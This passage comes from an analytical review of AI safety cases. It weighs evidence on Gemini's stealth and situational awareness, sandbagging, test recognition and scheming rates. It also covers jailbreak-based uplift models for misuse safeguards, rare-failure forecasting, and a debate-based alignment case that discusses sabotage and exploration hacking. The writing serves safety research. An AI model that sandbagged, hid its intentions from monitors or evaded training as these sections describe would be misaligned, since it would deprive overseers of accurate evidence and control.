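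The totals also depend on what counts as solving a challenge. In its cybersecurity tests, Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. By that rule, the model would have solved three awareness challenges instead of two. According to the review, Phuong and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and write that readers should take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt".

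### Three questions about the evidence

The external review appeared in April 2026. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework that Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, developed with Rushby. They had much less contact with Google DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

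Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, and listed defeaters. Two members weighed the test evidence by asking whether the tests capture the ability in question, whether the results are robust, and whether they transfer to deployment.

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests capture the ability? | Moderate support | Weak support |
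| Did the model robustly do badly on them? | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Does it lack the ability in deployment? | Weak support | Weak support |

The same scores can support a narrow claim moderately and a broad one weakly because the broad claim has more rival explanations. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for weighing evidence shows the difference with some illustrative figures. Suppose a model that could not do such tasks reliably would produce these scores with probability 0.9, and a model that could would produce them with probability 0.3. The weight of the evidence for the narrow claim is then (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. If a model with enough stealth to cause harm in deployment would still produce these scores with probability 0.7, because deployment would give it tools and memory that the tests left out, the weight for the deployment claim is only (0.9 − 0.7)/(0.9 +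 0.7) = 0.125. The reviewers published no numbers because they thought any such probabilities would be too subjective. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence, but they did not find the resulting ratings useful.

Nine of the awareness suite's 11 challenges require the model to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, rather than awareness. Nearly all the tests consist of a single session, so they miss any awareness that builds up as an agent works in the same place for weeks.

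The reviewers found that only two of the stealth tests meaningfully supported Google's claim. A third was a long task, so Gemini's poor results on it could have come from weak planning. Gemini roughly matched people on two others, which the reviewers treated as weak evidence against the claim. One of those two measured influence over human decisions, which may depend more on persuasion than on stealth.

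### Does severe harm require stealth?

Even perfect tests would not be enough if a model could cause severe harm without much stealth. Google's requirement of top human-level stealth rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. To test that claim, the reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm under such oversight.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system made a bad change without trying to hide anything, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

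Knight Capital is a weaker example than the review suggests, because the firm lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, and one example is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

This example does not refute the narrower claim about scheming. Companies release so many updates that a few go badly wrong by chance. A scheming model would have to cause such a failure on purpose without making its reviewers suspicious. That takes some stealth, but probably far less than the most skilled humans have, since careless people have done comparable damage by accident. The reviewers briefly mention a closer parallel, in which the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid his positions from his supervisors. He acted deliberately,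 and the reviewers do not think he needed top human-level stealth.

There is also little evidence that severe harm requires "basic" awareness. Google cites expert consensus, but the reviewers found that its sources support only the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. A deployment can also give the model information it would otherwise have to discover. For example, an agent that could not work out which systems it can reach may find them listed in its instructions.

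### An inability that depends on someone else's controls

Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability arguments, in which a system cannot do something even without safeguards, from control arguments, in which it cannot do so with the safeguards in place. Google presents its case as an inability argument, but the level of stealth a model needs depends on who is monitoring it.

Write s for the model's stealth and o for the stealth it would need to get past a particular deployer's controls. The stealth half of Google's case then claims that

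s < o.

The tests provide evidence about s, but the deployer determines o. If a company lets the same model change its products without review, o falls and the claim may become false, even though the test scores stay the same.

Google sets o at the top human level by assuming that oversight works as well for AI systems as for employees, an assumption the RobotCorp team dropped. The safety case diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that oversight had been enough in the past. Phuong and colleagues say o might be lower for an AI because it can act faster than people and has more opportunities to cause harm. They add that its code may be too sophisticated for reviewers to understand, or there may be too much of it to review properly, and that commercial pressure may weaken oversight further.

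Google could measure much of this by planting faults, as the RobotCorp team proposed, but its published case contains no such figures. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. Controls probably vary between teams, so a claim about the whole company would depend on the team with the weakest controls.

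### Drawing out the model's best performance

A test score is a lower bound on ability, because a model may be able to do more than it did in testing. An inability argument therefore needs a bridge condition that the testers drew out the model's best performance (elicitation). Google's use of fifty attempts and helpful software is a reasonable start, but better software, more computing time or training on similar tasks might have raised the scores. A user who later adds any of these could get better performance from the model than Google did.

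Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) give results from the same tests on newer models. These results show how hard it is to interpret a low score.

| Model | Stealth challenges | Awareness challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 solved | 2 of 11 solved |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 of 4 solved | 3 of 11 solved |
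| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Almost 100% success on three that no earlier model had solved consistently; inconsistent on others |

Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases, and much lower on one of the stealth challenges where the older model had matched people. Yet it solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with six for the older model. The lower stealth score might be noise, or training might have made Gemini 3 Pro less willing to do such tasks. The testers might have elicited its abilities less well, or it might have underperformed on purpose. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and only some of them would mean the model is safer.

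Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three awareness challenges that its predecessors had failed. Google tested it in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning, which may explain some of the gain. Google concluded that the model was still below the level that would trigger a closer assessment. According to the review, Phuong and colleagues expected their case to cover immediate successors for about four months. If Google had relied on a similar allowance in November, it would not have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

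**Sandbagging** means deliberately scoring below one's ability. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that it could have affected their results, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule it out or to estimate how much it would matter. The reviewers also point out that accepting a low awareness score involves circular reasoning, because one has to assume that the model was not aware enough to produce that score on purpose.

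Sandbagging seems an unlikely explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on the tests. The model would have had to recognise the tests, see why failing them was useful, and fail convincingly hundreds of times, but Google's testers found that it often could not form a credible plan. This reply weakens as models get better at planning, and the same argument now has to cover those models too.

Testers can look for sandbagging by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps after a few examples, which would suggest that it already had the skill. They can also read its reasoning. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. Reading the transcripts could expose a model that writes down its plan to fail, but not one that holds back without writing about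 it.

### Models that recognise tests

The other bridge condition is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Recent models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real deployments. The frontier models scored well above chance, and even the four open-source models had an AUROC of about 0.8. But a model that can tell when asked may not notice during a task. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an alignment test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. A model can also notice without mentioning it, so the 9% figure may understate how often the model noticed.

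The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, inserting or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models (models released for anyone to run). In a third, researchers found that models may become safer after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested.

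In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google's researchers report that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester tried to provoke them. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which usually made them act more safely but sometimes led them to misbehave.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and m₂ its rate in the tests it takes for real use. The testers observe

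r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₂.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2.5% of test scenarios, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 9% of the tests, its rate in the rest is 2.7%, so the correction is negligible. If it recognises half, the rate is 5%, and if it recognises 80%, the rate is 12.5%. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting only the transcripts in which it mentions the test could make a large correction look small. The correction would shrink, or even reverse, if the model also misbehaved in tests it recognised.

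Google's inability tests are less exposed to this problem because the testers told the model to pursue the bad goal. They needed it to try its hardest, whatever it would have done without that instruction. But a model trained to behave safely might not try its hardest at a task that looks like a safety test, and its score would then understate its ability.

A deployer can use operating data to check part of this bridge condition. It could rerun ordinary tasks from its logs as tests and see whether the model performs and behaves as it did in deployment. A larger difference on tasks that look artificial would suggest that recognizing a test affects the results. Logs are much less useful for showing that a model lacks stealth. Neither a harmless model nor one that perfectly concealed its covert actions would leave a record of them, so a deployer could not distinguish the two from a clean log.

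### A research paper under a deployment standard

Phuong and colleagues released their tests for others to use, and the reviewers praise the tests as thoughtful and the argument as clear. The argument is easier to check than most public justifications for releasing AI models. Phuong and colleagues had already identified ten of the reviewers' 20 defeaters, including sandbagging, test recognition and most of the weaknesses in the oversight assumption. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google.

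The standard they applied may have been too strict. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, and they judged the paper as support for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google had used it that way or meant it as research. In November 2025, Google DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

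But the inability argument already influences practical judgements. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm. Their stated reason was that the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. A paper that supports such judgements needs to meet a higher standard than exploratory research, but Phuong and colleagues listed defeaters without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

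### Starting with hazards

The reviewers looked for weak steps in the existing safety case, while Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers build such cases. They argue that too many safety cases start after development and justify a release by the absence of bad test results. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence.

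Developers would begin by describing the system and its setting and identifying hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They would then try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the risk from those they could not eliminate, and record the remaining risk. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept that risk or pay for more work. The safety case would explain these decisions, and people would keep revising it until the system was retired. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for two hazardous events, with controls from development, deployment and the period after release. One of the events is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

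Starting with hazards would have changed which abilities Google needed to test in Gemini. Google's threat modelling covers a scheming model that sabotages code, research and decisions. The external reviewers did their own analysis and found routes to severe harm that need neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an employee might give an agent far too much access, or a team might rely on AI for so long that its members no longer understand their own systems. Low scores on Google's tests would not rule out either of these.

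The demand that a safety case hold throughout the system's life is also well founded. The case relies on the model lacking situational awareness and planning ability. These abilities make a model more useful, so developers usually try to increase them, whereas engine makers don't try to make their engines more likely to fail.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which hazardous events a safety case for a frontier model should cover, and that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for such models. AI also lacks the detailed standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. The example Feakins and colleagues give shows how to arrange the evidence, but does not establish that any particular model is safe. A hazard analysis might still show that a developer has to test for stealth, which would bring back the problems of eliciting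 a model's capabilities and of models recognizing tests.

Google has since moved some way towards continuing assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model's abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. From then on, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, taking into account the model's tendencies, the defences against it and its high-risk uses inside the company. Google can then no longer base its safety argument on the model's inability to undermine control, and if it relies on the model's good tendencies, it becomes more important that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The framework requires a full safety case only at its higher, "critical"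 levels, so a model could reach the tracked level without one.

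## Safeguards against misuse, with monitoring inside the argument

Once a model can help with serious harm, its developer can't use an inability argument and has to show instead that safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents such a case for a hypothetical AI assistant. One of its premises is monitoring after release, in which the developer keeps attacking its own safeguards while the assistant is in use and updates the estimate of harm with each new result.

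The top-level claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold. Clymer and colleagues do not specify the kind of misuse or the measure of harm, which might be deaths or financial losses per year. Their case is about novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They exclude skilled and well-funded groups by claiming separately that the assistant adds to the risk in no other way. The only evidence for that separate claim is experts' reading of the capability tests.

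The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect harmful content), checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards, and updates the system daily to block the ones it learns about.

### How effort becomes expected harm

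Specialists write a set of requests that represents what a misuser would need. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Each member's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer does not ban red-team accounts during the test, but adds the delay each ban would have caused, which a second red team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves.

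The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, and p(t) the probability of success after t days. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for a world with no assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.) Safeguards enter the model only as lost time. If a misuser makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

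p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The misuser gets just as far as before, but later, and more people give up on the way.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a harmful project takes 194 days without an assistant. With an unprotected assistant it takes 88 requests at two a day, or 44 days. The red team finds that the safeguards add 60 days, making 104. Experts estimate that there are 20 attempts a year, which last 30 days on average beyond the two-week minimum, with a constant chance of giving up each day. Of the people who finish the work, 1% cause $1 billion of damage. The share who persist for t days is e^(−(t−14)/30), which gives 37% for 44 days, 5% for 104 days and 0.2% for 194 days. The uplift with safeguards is therefore

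20 × $1 billion × 1% × (0.0498 − 0.0025) ≈ $9.5 million a year,

compared with $73 million without them. If the threshold is $20 million, the developer can release the assistant.

Suppose that three months after release the red team finds a faster method, and the safeguards add only 20 days of delay. The estimate rises to $37 million, so the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The uplift crosses the threshold when the delay falls to about 38 days, so the developer could set an alarm somewhat above that level, like the safety performance indicators for driverless cars. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to write the case, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a bounty programme as another source of continuous updates.

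### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Status | Can monitoring update it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get requests past the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated | Yes |
| Time lost to bans | Measured by a second red team; experts adjust for illegal methods | Yes |
| Requests per day | Elicited from experts, who use capability tests | Partly, from accounts the developer catches |
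| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Elicited from experts, who use capability tests | No |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Elicited from experts | No |
| Attempts per year | Elicited from experts | Only the attempts the developer detects |
| How long people persist | Elicited from experts | Only up to the point of a ban |
| Damage per success | Elicited from experts | No |
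| Attempts are independent and evenly spread over the year | Assumed | Partly |
| The assistant affects risk only by saving time | Assumed | No |
| The developer responds within a month | Assumed, from a written policy | Yes, from drills and past repairs |

The measured inputs describe the safeguards, but nearly all the information about potential attackers comes from experts. Expert assessment is the only evidence for five of the lower-level claims, including the claim that the test requests are representative.

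Clymer and colleagues say that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. The hardest to defend is the assumption that misuse attempts are independent, because they stop being independent as soon as somebody shares a jailbreak. It is also not enough for red-team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, because a novice can copy the best published method. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues let the red team look for jailbreaks wherever a misuser could, including on black markets.

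### One estimate moved tenfold

The table changes one expert estimate at a time in the example above and leaves the red team's result at 60 days.

| Expert estimate | Uplift without safeguards | Uplift with safeguards | Result against $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $73 million | $9.5 million | Passes |
| 200 attempts a year instead of 20 | $731 million | $95 million | Fails |
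| 2 attempts a year instead of 20 | $7.3 million | $0.9 million | Passes even without safeguards |
| People persist for 300 extra days instead of 30 | $71 million | $38 million | Fails |

The uplift is proportional to the number of attempts, so experts whose estimates of that number differ tenfold can disagree about whether the assistant needs safeguards at all. Persistence barely changes the uplift from an unprotected assistant, but it determines how much of that uplift a delay removes. The same 60-day delay removes 87% of the uplift when people give up easily, and only 46% when they are patient. In either of the failing rows, the safeguards would have to add about 100 days of delay to pass.

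If a developer chooses pessimistic values throughout, three estimates that are each ten times too high can make the result a thousand times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative would be "crying wolf". They call the uplift model a toy with very uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. That seems right when the model is used to compare one set of safeguards with another, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out. Comparing the result with a fixed threshold is much less reliable.

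### Days to detect, days to repair

A universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, removes the whole delay at once. The claim then survives only if

days to detect + days to repair < days a misuser still needs.

Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to respond. When they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards with their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and they are inconsistent about when the month begins. In a footnote they include the time taken to notice the problem, but in the claim they start the month when the developer identifies the risk. On the second reading, the developer has another two months to notice the problem, and they give no figure for how long noticing takes.

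Suppose in the example a jailbreak appears on day 0, the developer notices it on day 20, and the repair takes ten days. Someone who starts on day 0 needs 44 days, so they won't finish before the repair on day 30. But other people are already partway through, and they keep their progress.

| Days already spent when the jailbreak appears | Days still needed | Finishes before the repair on day 30? |
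|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | No |
| 26 | 33 | No |
| 52 | 22 | Yes |
| 78 | 11 | Yes |

Anyone who has already worked for more than about 33 days can finish in time. The simulation accounts for this progress, and one person finishing does not necessarily breach the threshold, which is set on expected harm per year. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic. No repair would be quick enough for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

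Deciding whether a report is serious also takes time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes about two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another claim from shortly after the launch, which the company said was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. Agreeing on such a scale before release would shorten the response, provided someone other than the developer can check how it is applied.

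### From thousands of test queries to billions

A test of a few thousand queries can miss failures that will occur among the billions that users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast these failures. A model's answers to the same query also vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on a later try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 313 harmful queries on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries when each was sent once, and to 74% at least once when each was sent 10,000 times.

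Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) suggests that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer queries. In practice, if one writes the worst query's probability as 10^(−k), then k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose k is 5 for the worst of 100 queries and 4 for the worst of 1,000, so that it shrinks by a fifth.

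| Number of queries | k | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.05 | about 1 in 110 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 1.05 | about 1 in 11 |

An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would have shown no harmful answers, but the forecast is that at least one user in a billion will find a query that produces one about 9% of the time.

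When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. These are good results for such a hard problem, but a tenfold error is as large as the changes that reversed the conclusion in the uplift example. Their deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than their tests, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

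The method requires, as a bridge condition, that test and future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, though they recognise that adversaries may adapt to the model.

### Later tests of the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. Such forecasts can fail when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. If one query in 10,000 uses a particularly effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no example, while a billion queries would contain about 100,000. The ten highest scores in the test then come from ordinary queries and contain no information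 about the trick.

This can happen even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution, so a developer cannot prevent it just by sampling fairly. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the forecast line. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by about 3 on the toxic prompts. Their training experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they tested new tasks only of the kinds they had trained on.

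Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result. After measuring 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, they accurately forecast the highest risk among the unseen ones. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, split at random, so they had measured other versions of almost every unseen query. The experiment also showed that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a reason to sample many versions of each request.

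Their main contribution is a way to measure p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and reweight the results to match the original. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the two versions and extrapolate along the blend. They also suggest that the regularity Jones and colleagues found may reflect variation among the prompts in a dataset more than variation in the model's answers. If so, a developer would have to check for the regularity again with each new set of users. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for small models depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.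 A safety case should therefore state that preference before anyone chooses the estimator.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of how often a new model will give bad replies against the rates after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad ones. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

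Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for the bridge condition, at least for ordinary users over a few months. It is weaker evidence about misusers, who have a reason to change what they ask. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10%).

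### Misuse that leaves no record

A log of blocked requests records only the misuse that the developer detected, so it doesn't show how much was missed. A developer that catches 50 misusers in a month had about 56 in total if it catches 90% of them, and 500 if it catches 10%. A red team can measure the detection rate for methods it knows, but not for methods that only misusers know.

Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of the total number of misusers. Suppose classifiers identify 40 misusers, outside tips identify 30, and 12 people are on both lists. If the sources are independent, the classifiers catch about 40% of all misusers, the same share as among those identified by tips (12 of 30). That implies 100 misusers, of whom 42 are on neither list. But careless people are more likely to be on both lists, so the true number is probably higher.

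The telemetry also covers only what happens on the developer's service. Someone can collect answers, close the account and do the rest of the work elsewhere, perhaps with another company's model. The developer would then never learn whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the uplift model is about. A year without a successful attempt is also weak evidence that the safeguards work. With the original figures, the chance of such a year is 99% with safeguards and 93% with an unprotected assistant, so Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives it a weight of only about 0.03.

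In their 2026 reports, developers address some of this by looking beyond their own logs. A Risk Report from Anthropic lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence, later review of stored traffic and rapid response among its safeguards. One section covers the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks and the company's response to them. These sources can reveal a jailbreak that the classifiers missed, but only if somebody reports, sells or discusses it. OpenAI's forecasts also have gaps, because Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, developers' direct access to the models and users who do not share their data. OpenAI may still monitor that traffic for abuse, but a misuser could choose one of those routes and have no effect on the forecast.

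Anthropic has also published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. This makes the claim narrower and easier to check, though someone still has to argue that the excluded harms are acceptable. In biology, the company accepts that it will block some legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted request, a less capable model, Opus 5, receives it instead. An uplift model would therefore have to include any help Opus 5 gives, and could not assume that blocked requests provide no uplift.

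The restrictions can change from one model to the next. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that the newer model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A red team's results for Fable 5 would therefore not cover that use, and the developer would need to revalidate the set of test requests and the estimate of uplift.

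## A research agent trained by debate, and what theory leaves to measurement

Safeguards can prevent people from misusing a model, but they do not address a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. For that, a developer needs an alignment safety case, which argues that a system will not cause severe harm on its own initiative even though it could. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched one for AISI in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns a model slightly better than people at AI research, so it cannot argue that the model is incapable of severe harm. Its central evidence is theory about how training shapes the model, whereas earlier sketches relied mainly on test results.

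### An adviser and an offline agent

Only the company that built the model would use it, and only for AI research. The model would run as two separate copies, an adviser and an agent. The adviser discusses research ideas with developers and cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how a piece of software should store its working context, and let it use the machines freely for perhaps 12 hours. It returns something like a research paper that would take a person one or two weeks, and the developers then reset the data centre.

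The main danger is sabotage, in which the agent returns false results that mislead the company's research. The agent might also hide malicious code in its output or escape from the data centre, but Buhl and colleagues analyse only sabotage. The adviser needs a separate argument because it could manipulate the developers it talks to. A further argument has to show that the two copies are no more dangerous together.

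### How debate trains a model

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers so that it gives more of them. If a judge cannot tell whether an answer is right, training rewards answers that merely look right. In debate training, two AI debaters argue about an answer, the judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, proposed the method with two colleagues in 2018.

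*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the company has installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the whole change.

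If every claim splits into ten sub-claims and the debate goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 sub-claims at the bottom. Buhl and colleagues assume that judging all of them would usually give the right answer, but this would take far too much work. A debate follows one path and needs only one judgement, at the end. Good debaters foresee where each path leads, so the result of one debate is evidence about the whole tree of claims, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about their opening moves.

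### The four claims

Training has reached an approximate equilibrium when neither debater could gain much by playing differently. The safety case has four claims, in which ε′ is the share of wrong answers at equilibrium and ε is a slightly higher limit on that share when the system is in use.

| Claim | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and training results that level off | Evidence that training found the best strategies |
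| At equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are mistaken | A theorem about the rules of debate, and experiments on human judges | Evidence that the theorem's conditions hold for real research questions |
| Continued training keeps the error rate below ε | A property of the setting: debate checks every answer, and the company keeps retraining the model | A proof that applies to neural networks |
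| The setting tolerates an error rate of ε | Properties of the setting: no outside connection and regular resets | Evidence that mistakes cannot combine to cause serious harm |

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument this way, though they hope better techniques will change that. They left some of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty. The argument depends mostly on three assumptions: exploration guarantees, no obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

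### Exploration guarantees

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. A model with its own goals could therefore avoid certain strategies, such as making a counterargument that would expose its plans, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards in this way.

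No known test reliably shows whether a model is holding back during training. Rewards level off when a model has found the best strategies, but also when it avoids trying them, so a flat reward curve is weak evidence by Bloomfield and Rushby's formula. Buhl and colleagues suggest several possible tests. In one, developers freeze the first debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward does not fall, it probably was not holding back. But the opponent might be holding back too, especially if both debaters come from the same model.

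Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on this problem in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained models to underperform at certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost performance. Some models resisted this training while still doing well at other tasks. Monitoring software could identify these models, and training on examples of good work quickly restored their abilities. These results are encouraging, but the models had written out their plans to underperform, and a developer may have no examples of good work on tasks where people cannot judge the answers. The experiments show that exploration hacking is possible, so this assumption looks harder to defend than it did in 2025.

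Training can also fail to reach the equilibrium without any scheming. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn what the judge will accept. They found problems that two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters cannot learn. Competitive training may therefore not find good strategies even when they provably exist.

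### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano described another problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

They illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Under the original rules, a debater who cannot locate the flaw loses.

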